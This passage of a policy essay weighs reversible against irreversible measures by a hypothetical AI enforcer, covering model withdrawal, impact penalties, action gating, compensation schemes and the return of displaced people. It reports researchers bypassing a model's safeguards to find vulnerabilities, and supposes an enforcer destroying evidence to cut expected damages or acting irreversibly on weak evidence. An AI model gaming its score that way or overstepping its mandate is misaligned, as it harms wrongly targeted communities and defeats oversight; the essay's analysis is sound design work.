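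The FTC may be moving away from deletion orders. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said such orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures". On the same day, the agency announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group that required no deletion, according to Law360. The FTC has also reversed a milder measure. In December 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that generated customer reviews, and a year later, under new leadership, it set the ban aside, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. If the original order had made Rytr delete a model, setting the order aside would not have restored the model.

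The largest withdrawal so far came in June 2026. According to Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone on 12 June. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

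The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Nobody had to rebuild the models because they had stayed on Anthropic's servers. If the government had ordered their deletion, it could not have reversed its decision so easily.

Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic says its own tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the company accepted a lasting change to end a temporary measure that had little basis. An AI enforcer could gain similar leverage by sealing a laboratory. The community might abandon its appeal and half its research because agreeing to the enforcer's terms was the fastest way to reopen. To prevent this, the tribunal should set the conditions for lifting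 a seal, and any deal between the two sides should need its approval.

### Building reversibility into AI systems

Researchers first tried to make AI systems avoid irreversible acts by penalising them during training. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability. It compares the current situation with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and asks how easily the agent could still bring about each possible state of the world:

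penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) ranges from 0, if the agent can never get from state x to state s, to 1, if it is already there. A robot that breaks a vase can never again reach any state in which the vase is whole, so all those states add to the penalty. A robot that moves the vase across the room adds very little to the penalty, because it can carry the vase back.

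Soon afterwards, Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced attainable utility preservation, which uses goals instead of states. The agent receives a set of extra goals, which can even be random, and incurs a penalty whenever an action leaves it more or less able to achieve them than doing nothing would. Penalizing gains also discourages the agent from gathering power it doesn't need.

Both methods would suit an enforcer poorly because they measure only what the agent can still do. An enforcer that could rebuild a laboratory would receive only a small penalty for burning it down, even if it never rebuilt it and the community couldn't do so alone.

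Researchers tested these penalties mainly in small simulated worlds. Today's agents use hundreds of software tools, and much of the later work involves checking each action just before it happens. Waghmare and Sufi describe several such systems. POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse a proposed action and blocks the action if it does not seem reversible enough. SagaLLM plans compensating steps in case a later part of a task fails. ACRFence records irreversible effects so that an agent restored from a backup doesn't repeat them, for example by paying the same bill twice.

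*Can You Undo It?*, their own study, sorts actions into five classes.

| Class | What recovery would take | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing changed | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state itself | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
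| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or effort without a clear limit | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools that agents can use. They put 333 in R0, the category for tools that change nothing. They labelled 115 of the other 203 irreversible, often because the tool sends information to outsiders.

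The labels were hard to agree on. Sufi reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were more cautious and 6 were less cautious. The sample included all 31 tools labeled restorable in the draft, but Sufi gave that label to only two tools. Many differences came from assumptions, such as whether to count the chance that an outsider had noticed the change. Sufi was the only reviewer and also an author, so the study can't establish which labels were right. But the results suggest that people who share a definition of "reversible" may still disagree about half the time when they apply it.

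The dangerous mistake for an AI enforcer is to label an irreversible measure reversible, because the enforcer would then act without waiting. Two rules in the classification would help prevent this. A tool that nobody has classified counts as R4, and an action that can be undone only from a backup doesn't count as R1 until the system confirms that the backup exists. Similarly, sealing a laboratory should count as reversible only after someone has confirmed that the freezers have power and named the person who must reopen the building.

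The recovery experiments give another reason to check each case separately. As with saved files, an undo could erase a colleague's later work in other systems. In a version-control system, which records successive changes to code, a colleague added a change after the agent's, and undoing the latest change removed the colleague's and left the agent's in place. Deleting a table that the agent had added to a database also deleted a row that someone else had since put in it, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

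A tribunal that lifts a seal after a year faces the same problem, because other people will have made plans based on the laboratory being closed. It should check what has changed before ordering everyone to put things back.

Developers' published rules also single out irreversible acts. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be especially careful before destructive actions, because that is generally when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. OpenAI, in its Model Spec, asks its models to avoid unintended side effects, especially ones that are hard to reverse. These rules still depend on the model following them at the right moment, and even an explicit reminder often failed to stop Claude Mythos 5 if the reminder came too early. A software lock on destructive commands would be more dependable than an instruction.

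Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval lead to fatigue and superficial consent. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their gate to recordings of agents at work, it would have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per ordinary task. A tribunal that had to approve every inspection and every padlock would soon approve demolitions just as quickly. Reversible measures should therefore go ahead without prior approval, so that the tribunal can focus on irreversible ones.

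### Seals that never come off

The case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, shows how long a temporary measure can last. In October 2001 a UN committee listed him as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. A freeze is meant to be preventive, and the owner keeps legal title to the assets. In 2010 a European Union court observed that ten years is a substantial part of a human life and that it was now an open question whether the freeze was still preventive or had become a form of confiscation. The UN removed Kadi from its list in 2012.

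It is easier to forget a seal than to order a demolition. Once a laboratory is sealed, the enforcer has no reason to hurry, the neighbours feel safe, and the researchers find other jobs. Each seal should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the enforcer persuades the tribunal to renew it, with stronger evidence each time. The tribunal should also have a duty to rule before that date, so that a slow ruling doesn't let a guilty laboratory reopen. Once a seal has lasted so long that the laboratory could not realistically restart, the tribunal should judge the seal by the standard for destruction.

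### Cheap measures and weak evidence

An enforcer will use a measure more often if mistakes with it do less harm. With the numbers in the laboratory example, destroying is better than unprotected waiting only if the enforcer is at least 91% sure of guilt, while sealing is better if the enforcer is at least 25% sure. An enforcer acting at the 25% threshold would seal three innocent laboratories for every guilty one. Replacing a wrongful destruction with a wrongful sealing saves 970 units, but 33 additional wrongful sealings would use up that saving.

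Critics saw this danger in the withdrawal of the two Claude models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government did not publish the order. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration still hadn't released its framework for AI models, which he called a de facto licensing system.

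These criticisms are about missing standards, and they would have been stronger if the government had destroyed the models. To address them, a framework can require the enforcer to publish its evidence for every seal, meet a minimum standard of proof, and accept an early hearing if the community asks for one. Wrongful seals should also count against the enforcer's record, because an enforcer scored only on wrongful demolitions would learn to seal everything.

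### Dangers that escape

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea stopped its plutonium programme and let international inspectors seal and monitor about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and that December North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. The world knew at once that something was wrong, but nobody was prepared to stop it. North Korea later said that it had extracted the plutonium, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

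Sealing a model can't contain every danger. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the developer. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are public. A withdrawal like the one in June would then accomplish little. Ordering the developer to delete its copy would accomplish no more, so the failure of a reversible measure does not by itself justify an irreversible one. The enforcer should have to show that destruction would work where sealing would not.

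Sealing and guarding a laboratory or plant can make a later emergency decision more reliable. Before the seal is in place, the enforcer has to infer guilt from purchases and gene sequences. If someone cuts through the seal and heads for the freezers, the enforcer has much better evidence that it must act before the tribunal can rule. This works only if innocent people have no need to break in. Staff who see through a window that their animals are starving will also force the door, so the enforcer should treat a broken seal as a sign of guilt only if staff already have a lawful way to get inside.

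## Compensation when nothing can be restored

Even with locks and seals, an AI enforcer will sometimes wrongly destroy something. The best-known rule for such cases comes from a dispute over a nitrate factory at Chorzów in Upper Silesia. Poland took over the factory in 1922, when that part of the region passed to it from Germany, and the Permanent Court of International Justice later held that this violated a treaty between the two countries. In 1928 the court held that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". Poland had to return the factory or, if that was impossible, pay what its return would have been worth, plus damages for any remaining loss.

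Germany and Poland agreed that it was too late to return the factory, so they argued about the amount of compensation. The judges refused to limit it to the factory's value on the day Poland took over. A state would owe that much for a lawful expropriation, and if it owed no more for an unlawful one, it would gain nothing by obeying the law. The judges ordered an expert valuation, but the two countries settled before the experts finished.

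The UN's International Law Commission built on this ruling in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state that breaks international law must restore the earlier situation unless this is materially impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. It must pay for any remaining financial loss and give "satisfaction", such as an apology, for other injuries. The articles are not a treaty, and a right to redress may bring little in practice, as Iraq found after the Osirak raid.

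### When payment replaces consent

In an influential 1972 article, the American lawyers Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways of protecting an interest, which they called property rules and liability rules. Under a property rule, nobody may take a house unless the owner agrees to sell it. Under a liability rule, someone may take the house without asking but must then pay a price that a court sets.

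When an enforcer acts now and pays later, people have only a right to compensation, even if the framework gives them a right to refuse. Calabresi and Melamed saw the same problem with theft. If thieves who were caught only had to pay for what they took, they could take anything at a price set by a court, without the owner's agreement, so the criminal law adds a punishment.

Liability rules are also useful for preventing holdouts. If a town needs land from a thousand owners for a park, each can demand an absurd price unless a court sets it. Similarly, a community with a dangerous laboratory might refuse every offer. That is a reason to let a tribunal override the refusal, but it doesn't follow that the enforcer should have that power.

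In an earlier chapter of *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick asks why a society shouldn't permit any violation of rights as long as the victim is fully compensated, meaning left no worse off than if the violation hadn't happened. One of his answers is that permitting this would make people afraid. If ten communities lose their laboratories by mistake, a thousand others will worry that they are next, and nobody will compensate them for that fear.

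Full compensation can also leave the owner with no share of the gain from enforcement. Suppose a community would give up its device for 100 units and its neighbours would pay up to 500 to be rid of it. In a voluntary deal, the price would fall between those amounts. If the enforcer destroys the device and the tribunal awards full compensation, the community receives 100 and the neighbours keep the whole gain of 400.

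Nozick allows some acts without prior consent if those responsible compensate the people affected, and if finding those people or negotiating with them beforehand would cost too much. This exception does little to justify an AI enforcer's actions, because an AI that has watched a laboratory for weeks can identify the people whose consent it needs.

An emergency can justify acting first, but whoever acts still owes compensation for the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship's crew kept their vessel tied to a dock in Duluth during a violent storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. Since the storm, not the payment, justified the crew's decision, an enforcer that acts without an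 emergency cannot justify its action by paying compensation.

Nozick also thought that people can owe compensation for a justified ban. In his example, a man with epilepsy is forbidden to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel. He may never have harmed anyone, and driving is an ordinary part of life, so the people the ban protects must compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by helping to pay for taxis. The same reasoning could apply if the framework, as a precaution, forbids one community to use a device that most communities use safely. That community would have a claim to compensation even if it lost its appeal.

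### Other means and other ends

Taxis let the man go where he was already going. *Theories of Compensation* (1989), by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, calls this means-replacing compensation because it gives people other means to the same ends. Ends-displacing compensation helps people pursue something else that leaves them equally satisfied overall. Goodin's example is offering the bereaved a Mediterranean cruise. Even if the cruise made them as happy as before, it would not restore the relationship they had lost. He considers this kind inferior because people care about their particular projects and how these fit together, as well as their total satisfaction.

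Ends-displacing compensation helps people pursue other goals in place of the ones they can no longer pursue. The Sioux have refused it for decades. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of about $106 million for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken from them in 1877. They wanted the land back and declined the money, which has since grown with interest to more than a billion dollars.

In the laboratory case, much of the compensation can replace the means the researchers lost. A new building, new equipment and strains from another collection would let them continue their work. Even if the original strain was irreplaceable, a different one might lead to the same vaccine. But if the epidemic has passed in the meantime, the researchers have also lost the end the vaccine was meant to serve.

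The technology case is harder. Suppose the community worships through its device, which lets members feel what the others feel. If a weaker version would be legal and still work, the operator can pay for one. If not, the tribunal can offer only money for other things, which would leave the community richer but unable to worship, and so forced to change what it lives for.

This affects the decision to suspend enforcement, because the rule for weighing stays excludes any loss that could be remedied later. If the device is worth 1,000 units to the community and a cash award of 1,000 counts as a complete remedy, the recorded loss from a mistake is zero, and the enforcer may act on almost any suspicion. On Goodin's view, the loss should stay at or near 1,000. A tribunal should therefore deduct only compensation that would let the community continue what it was doing.

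One objection is that the distinction depends on how broadly we describe an end. If the end is "a good life", any large payment provides new means to it. As with restoration, the tribunal should define the end as the interest the framework protected, which here is this community's form of worship. A second objection is that some people would prefer the cash. They should be free to take it, but the enforcer shouldn't be able to make that choice for them in advance.

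### What three schemes have paid

In Britain's Horizon scandal, the Post Office and other authorities prosecuted hundreds of branch managers between 1999 and 2015 because the Horizon accounting software, supplied by Fujitsu, showed money missing from their branches. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) recounts that some went to prison, and others lost their businesses, homes or families. A group of 555 sued and settled in 2019 for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left them only about £12 million.

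In May 2020, the Post Office opened a scheme for people who had covered false shortfalls, and it first closed the scheme to applications that November, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026*. The 492 members of the group litigation who had no convictions waited until March 2023 for their own scheme, according to *Post Office GLO Scheme to close following successful delivery*.

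Payment has since become much faster. The business department's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) reports that £1,666 million had been paid to more than 13,300 people. Twenty months earlier, the total was £499 million, paid to over 3,300 people (*Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 29 November 2024*, 2025). Much of the increase probably came from an optional fixed sum of £75,000, which more than 9,300 people in the shortfall scheme have taken instead of a full assessment.

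| Claims | Received | Settled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon shortfalls, July 2026 | 14,609 | 12,260 | 84% |
| Horizon group litigation, July 2026 | 486 | 457 | 94% |
| Horizon convictions, July 2026 | 535 | 505 | 94% |
| Horizon shortfall appeals, July 2026 | 120 | 26 | 22% |
| Dutch additional damage, March 2026 | about 19,000 | about 3,300 | about 17% |

According to Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*, 87% of Horizon claims had been settled by late October and payments had passed £1.7 billion. But among the original 555 claimants, only 35 of the 63 whose convictions were overturned had settled by July, compared with 93% of those without convictions. Claims involving overturned convictions are larger and more complicated, and some of these people hadn't registered. But more than six years after the group's case ended, the people with some of the gravest injuries are the most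 likely to be still waiting. Hyde blames the slow and adversarial process mainly on the Post Office's own approach.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal has cost far more. For years the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay whole years of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. It used a risk-scoring algorithm to choose whom to check. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported in October 2026 that about 70,000 people had since come forward and that officials had recognised 44,000 as victims.

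Recognised parents receive at least €30,000 and can then claim for additional damage. The initial payments are largely finished, but only about 3,300 of some 19,000 applicants for additional compensation had a result by March 2026, according to government answers in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and running the schemes will take about a quarter of the €4.3 billion budgeted from 2026 onwards.

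The government wants every parent to have an offer by the end of 2027. A foundation that handles many of the additional claims finishes about 300 a month but needs to finish at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The member of parliament Moinat complained in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) that parents wait 180 days before the foundation starts on their claim.

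Some of the delay comes from paying the wrong people. Seven sources told the newspaper NRC that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, as Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reported. At €30,000 or more each, that would be at least €600 million, which the ministry won't reclaim. The quick first check also rejected 14,805 parents whom officials recognised after a full assessment. Some of them may be among the 20,000, so it is unclear which kind of mistake was more common.

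The number of people with a claim is also still growing. Officials have recognised more than 122,000 children as having suffered, and those paid so far have received about €7,000 on average. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm done to one victim's children, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). In a letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official gazette, the cabinet has conceded that for some families no amount of money can fully make up for the errors.

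In Prayagraj, residents waited four years for the Indian Supreme Court to award them a flat 1 million rupees per home. The court did not value each family's losses, and it gave the authority six weeks to pay. It had first suggested letting the residents rebuild at their own expense, on condition that they demolish the houses again if their appeals failed, but the residents couldn't afford it. All six claims succeeded, but few families can take a case that far.

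### Designing a fund

The British and Dutch governments designed their schemes after the harm, while the victims waited. A framework could set up its scheme before the enforcer's first action. The responsible operator should be liable whenever the tribunal finds the community innocent, even without proof of fault, because an outsider can rarely show which sensor or line of reasoning failed. Nuclear treaties from the 1960s take roughly this approach, requiring a plant's operator to pay for an accident whether or not the operator was careless, and to hold insurance or other security beforehand.

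The size of the fund depends on the error rate. In the earlier example of ten mistakes in 10,000 irreversible actions, losses of 1,000 units each come to 10,000 units, and a levy of one unit per action covers them. With an error rate of 1%, the levy would have to be ten units. The tribunal can adjust the levy as rulings accumulate. But one faulty sensor could cause all ten mistakes in the same week, so the fund should hold the full 10,000 units before the enforcer starts operating.

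Someone independent of both sides should value the loss, working from an inventory made before the destruction. If the enforcer made no inventory, the tribunal should accept any reasonable estimate from the community. The operator shouldn't run the compensation scheme itself, the way the Post Office runs the one for shortfall claims.

Interim payments matter most to people who have lost their homes or income. All 540 people who made an initial interim claim under the Horizon convictions scheme accepted the payment. Fixed sums also save time. The British sum generally ends the claim, while the Dutch €30,000 gave parents access to a second, slower procedure. Dutch officials paid it after a quick check that they often got wrong. An AI enforcer's victims, by contrast, would have a tribunal's ruling on their innocence before the fund paid in full. The fund could then offer a fixed sum for common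 losses, such as equipment, and assess only the unusual ones individually.

The community should also be able to ask for rebuilding instead of cash, an option that would have helped the residents of Prayagraj. An enforcer with machines that can demolish a factory may well be able to build one, and the valuer would not have to price the building. If the community does not want the enforcer's machines back on its land, the fund should pay another builder.

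### The damages multiplier

Paying every successful claim in full would still leave the operator facing only part of the harm, because many victims never claim or can't prove their case. In an article on punitive damages, Steven Shavell and his fellow economist Mitchell Polinsky (1998) set out the standard correction:

damages = L / q

where L is the loss and q is the chance that a wrongful act leads to a successful claim. If a loss of 100 is successfully claimed one time in four, damages must be 100 / 0.25, or 400. Over four wrongful acts, the operator pays 400 once, which equals the total loss.

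The Horizon figures suggest how low q can be. The Post Office had received 2,417 eligible shortfall claims by March 2021 and has received 12,192 since. If it had never accepted late claims, it would have heard from fewer than 17% of those who have now come forward, and the multiplier would have been about six. (Some late claims may be weaker, and it is still assessing part of them.)

The successful claimant could keep 100 of the 400, and the fund could hold the other 300 for victims who come forward later. This would also reduce the temptation to bring false claims.

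The multiplier also makes the tribunal's mistakes more expensive. Suppose 40 wrongful acts lead to ten successful claims, and the operator pays 4,000, which equals the harm done. If the tribunal also wrongly upholds five claims from guilty communities, the operator pays another 2,000 for harm it never caused, and may stop enforcing rules it should enforce. A better approach is to raise q. Automatic review and preserved evidence would bring q close to 1, and ordinary damages would then be enough.

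### Who pays, and whether it deters

Because an AI enforcer owns nothing, the fund could pay the community first and then recover what it can from the operator's deposit. Otherwise the public may have to pay for years. British taxpayers have funded most of the Horizon payments, and in June 2026 a committee of MPs was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Communities that the enforcer protects could reasonably contribute to the fund, since on Nozick's principle those who gain safety should help pay for it. But if they paid for everything, the operator would have little financial reason to be careful.

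Even large bills may not change how a public body behaves. By the end of 2025, Dutch courts had issued 17,937 orders requiring the office that compensates parents to decide by a deadline, usually with a daily penalty for lateness. The office missed the deadline in 14,083 cases, or 79%, according to the Tweede Kamer answers. It may have lacked the staff to comply, but the penalties also came out of public funds, so the officials who missed the deadlines didn't pay them.

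People can also treat a penalty as a price. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment in which six day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. About twice as many parents then came late, and the number stayed high after the fine ended. Many seem to have concluded that they were now paying for the extra time.

An AI enforcer would have no incentive to avoid damages unless its designers included them in the score it learns from. If they did, it might learn to demolish whenever the expected benefit exceeded the 400 units in damages. It could also reduce the expected damages by making successful claims rarer. If burning the notebooks cut the chance of a successful claim from one in four to one in twenty, the expected damages for a wrongful demolition would fall from 100 units to 20. Damages should therefore count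 against the operator, which can retrain or replace the system. In the AI's own score, a wrongful demolition should count as a violation that no payment cancels, and destroying evidence should count as a separate violation.

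## Returning people who were moved

When an AI enforcer has wrongly emptied a town, a tribunal can order it to bring the people back, because the town is usually still standing. In *Chafin*, a child's move to Scotland did not make her father's appeal moot, because a court could still order her return. Return also gives people back what they lost, so no one has to argue about its price. If the enforcer has burned down a laboratory, the tribunal may have only money to offer.

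Each year that return is delayed, it would help fewer of the people who were moved and harm more of the newcomers living in their homes. Suppose the enforcer moves a town of 1,000 people. Each year, 8% of those who would still go home die or decide to stay where they were moved, and 60 newcomers settle in the empty houses.

| Years since the move | Former residents who would return | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
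| 1 | 920 | 60 |
| 5 | 659 | 300 |
| 10 | 434 | 600 |
| 20 | 189 | 1,200 |

With these invented numbers, newcomers begin to outnumber the people who want to go home in the ninth year. In any real case, the enforcer could only slow the fall in the number of people who want to go home, but it could hold the number of newcomers at zero by keeping the houses empty.

A town also needs a minimum number of people. If the school and clinic can't run with fewer than 500, the town in this example can't reopen after about eight years, even though nearly half its residents would still return. Some families would return to a working town but not to an empty one, so a simple survey would undercount them. The tribunal could instead ask each family how many others would have to return, then move all the families whose conditions are met together.

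### The assurance in Nken

In *Nken*, the US Supreme Court relied on a mistaken government assurance when it held that deportation is not irreparable harm in itself. The government's lawyers had written that, "by policy and practice", officials helped people who won their appeals from abroad to return and restored their earlier immigration status.

The lawyers had cited no source for the statement, so immigrants' groups sued for the records behind it. In one of the released emails, a federal official wrote, "I know how to kick people out, but not how to get them in", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Immigration, deportation -- and no right to return?* (2012).

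In April 2012 the U.S. Department of Justice (2012) wrote to the Court to correct the record. It conceded that the government had no established procedure for returning people in 2009. Officials had decided case by case, would probably not return someone who had won if they didn't have to attend the remaining hearings, and expected people to pay their own fare. The department regretted suggesting "a more formal and structured process than existed", but, as SCOTUSblog reported, it did not concede that the original statement was wrong. It also told the justices they didn't need to do anything. Immigrants' advocates asked the Court to delete the passage from its opinion, according to the National Immigrant Justice Center's *Nken v. Holder*, but it was still there two years later.

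An unreliable promise of return can leave people worse off than no promise, because judges who trust it are more likely to refuse a stay. The rule for weighing stays ignores any loss that a later remedy would repair. Suppose wrongly moving a town causes a loss of 1,000 units, and prompt return would repair 900 of them. A tribunal that trusts the promise counts only the remaining 100. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the town is innocent, and that delaying a justified removal causes a loss of 20 units. The tribunal then calculates an expected loss of 5 from going ahead and 19 from waiting, so it refuses the stay and the enforcer may move the town at once.

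If the enforcer brings back only half of the people who win their appeals, the average loss is 550 units. The expected loss from immediate removal is then 27.5 units, and the tribunal should have made the enforcer wait. With these numbers, the promise to return people justifies immediate removal only if the enforcer keeps it at least 69% of the time. A tribunal should therefore count completed returns, and give no weight to the promise of an enforcer that has never completed one.

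### Winners who stayed abroad

In February 2012, shortly before the department's letter, the immigration enforcement agency ICE issued a written policy on returns. *Victory Denied* (Luo and McMahon, 2014), a study from New York University's immigrant rights clinic, examined how the policy worked. The study relies on lawyers' accounts of their cases and on government records obtained by groups the clinic had represented in a lawsuit. It shows where the return process failed, but doesn't estimate how many people who won their cases were able to return.

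The policy covered people who regained permanent residence by winning their cases, unless there were "extraordinary circumstances". It covered others only if ICE needed them in the country for further hearings. Nken was seeking asylum, so even he would have had no guarantee of return. ICE itself decided whether it needed someone, although it had deported them and was still opposing them in court.

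Immigration judges often set aside the cases of people who were still abroad, so those people couldn't finish them. Gideon Idowu had worked as a linguist for the FBI and feared the criminals in Nigeria whom he had helped to investigate. ICE deported him there anyway. A judge reopened his case in 2013 but then closed it again, reasoning that another hearing would be futile because the court couldn't order his return. He needed a determined lawyer to get back to the United States.

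Jo Desire came to the United States from Haiti at 14 and served in Vietnam. The government deported him in 2006 over a drug conviction, and he won his appeal in 2007. Officials told him to buy his own plane ticket, but he was having trouble buying food. He was stuck in Haiti for six years, and the immigration court shelved his case because he wasn't there. In 2013 appeal judges asked the government whether he could pursue the case from Haiti. Instead of answering, it dropped the charges and flew him back on a government plane. Luo and McMahon report that this took just over a week.

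So the government could have brought Desire home at any time, but did so only when leaving him there became awkward. Other people were delayed by ordinary mistakes. One embassy left a woman's travel letter in its mailroom until the day of her flight, the day before her hearing, and found it only because her lawyer kept calling. An airline turned away Vladimir Perez Santana because its staff didn't recognise his letter.

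A town's residents would be at least as likely to face such problems. Someone would have to coordinate hundreds of families, and if each family had to apply separately, the poorest and least organised would get home last.

### "Facilitate"

An immigration judge had forbidden the government to send Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran living in Maryland, to El Salvador. The government sent him there anyway on 15 March 2025, and admitted the error, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Noem v. Abrego Garcia* (2025). El Salvador put him in a maximum-security prison. District Judge Paula Xinis ordered the government to "facilitate and effectuate" his return, and Fortune (2025) reported that she gave it until midnight the following Monday.

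The deadline passed while the Supreme Court considered the order. On 10 April the justices upheld the requirement that the government "facilitate" Abrego Garcia's release from custody and, according to SCOTUSblog's *Noem v. Abrego Garcia*, ensure that his case was handled "as it would have been" if it had never sent him away. But they found the order's other term, "effectuate", unclear, and said it might exceed the judge's authority, since courts owe the president deference in foreign affairs.

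The government then argued that to facilitate his return, it only had to let him in if El Salvador chose to release him. El Salvador's president, who was holding deportees under a paid arrangement with Washington, said he would not send Abrego Garcia back. An appeals court told the government that "facilitate" is an active verb and requires real steps. Abrego Garcia returned on 6 June, twelve weeks after his deportation and eight weeks after the Supreme Court's ruling. He was under arrest on smuggling charges, which a court later dismissed, as Scripps News' *Kilmar Ábrego Garcia, mistakenly deported Maryland man, reportedly self-deporting to Spain* (2026) recounts.

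The government next tried to send Kilmar Abrego Garcia to Liberia (CBS News, *Judge to weigh government's effort to deport Kilmar Abrego Garcia to Liberia*). He left voluntarily for Spain on 24 November 2026. His lawyer told NPR that he was waiting for the present administration to end (*Kilmar Abrego Garcia leaves U.S. voluntarily for Spain*, 2026).

Twelve weeks is fast compared with Desire's six years, but few deportees have a Supreme Court ruling and worldwide press coverage to help them. An AI enforcer could use the same excuse if it had settled a town's people among neighbours who wouldn't release them. But the framework already forbids communities to hold anyone who wants to leave, so the tribunal could order the return itself by a set date. The attempt to send him to Liberia shows that a return isn't secure if the enforcer can immediately remove the same people on other grounds. For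 some years, the enforcer should therefore need the tribunal's permission to remove them again.

### The Chagos Islanders

Britain removed the whole population of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, between 1968 and 1973 so that the United States could build a military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. About 2,000 people went into exile, mostly in Mauritius and the Seychelles, and many later moved to Britain. Britain paid compensation in the 1970s and 1980s.

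The islanders first won in court in 2000, and Britain let them return to every island except Diego Garcia. But it didn't pay for houses, a water supply or a regular boat service, and nobody resettled. In 2004 it banned them again. They won twice more. JURIST's *UK court upholds right of return for Indian Ocean islanders* (2007) quotes the Court of Appeal calling the freedom to return "one of the most fundamental liberties known to human beings". In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the ban by 3 votes to 2.

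Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, thought the right had little practical value, because nobody could live on the islands without public money that Britain wasn't going to provide. This reasoning is hard to accept, because Britain itself had dismantled the islanders' way of life and refused to pay to restore it. The court then treated the loss of their right as less serious because they had so little left. An AI enforcer could likewise make any right of return look worthless by failing to maintain the water supply.

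In February 2026 four Chagossians landed on Île du Coin, one of the outer islands, and refused orders to leave. The territory's Supreme Court ruled in their favour on 31 March. Coast FM's *Ban on living on the outer Chagos Islands is overturned* (2026) reports that the court quashed both the 2004 ban and the orders to leave. The judge recorded that Britain had stopped organised visits for islanders in 2020 but still routinely gave permits to passing yachtsmen, according to No5's *Chagossian claimants successful in their judicial review claim before the Supreme Court* (2026). The British side appealed, and on 12 November the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling and held that the orders to leave were lawful, according to Le Mauricien's *Chagos : l'heure des décisions*.

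So at the end of 2026, more than 50 years after the last removals, the islanders have no enforceable right to live anywhere in the archipelago. Their best prospect may be a treaty of May 2025, in which Britain agreed to transfer the islands to Mauritius. Mauritius could then resettle every island except Diego Garcia. The transfer still hasn't happened. Mauritius expected a clear roadmap by December, according to Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation*. Even after a transfer, Mauritius would decide who goes and who pays, although some islanders reject its claim.

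### Homes in northern Cyprus

Returning the islanders to the outer Chagos islands would displace nobody, because those islands have stood empty. Well over 100,000 Greek Cypriots fled or had to leave northern Cyprus after Turkey invaded in 1974, and other families now live in their houses. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1996 that the Greek Cypriots still owned their property. In 2005 the authorities in the north set up a commission that could return a property, exchange it for another or pay for it. Its rules allowed prompt return mainly where the property had not passed to someone else.

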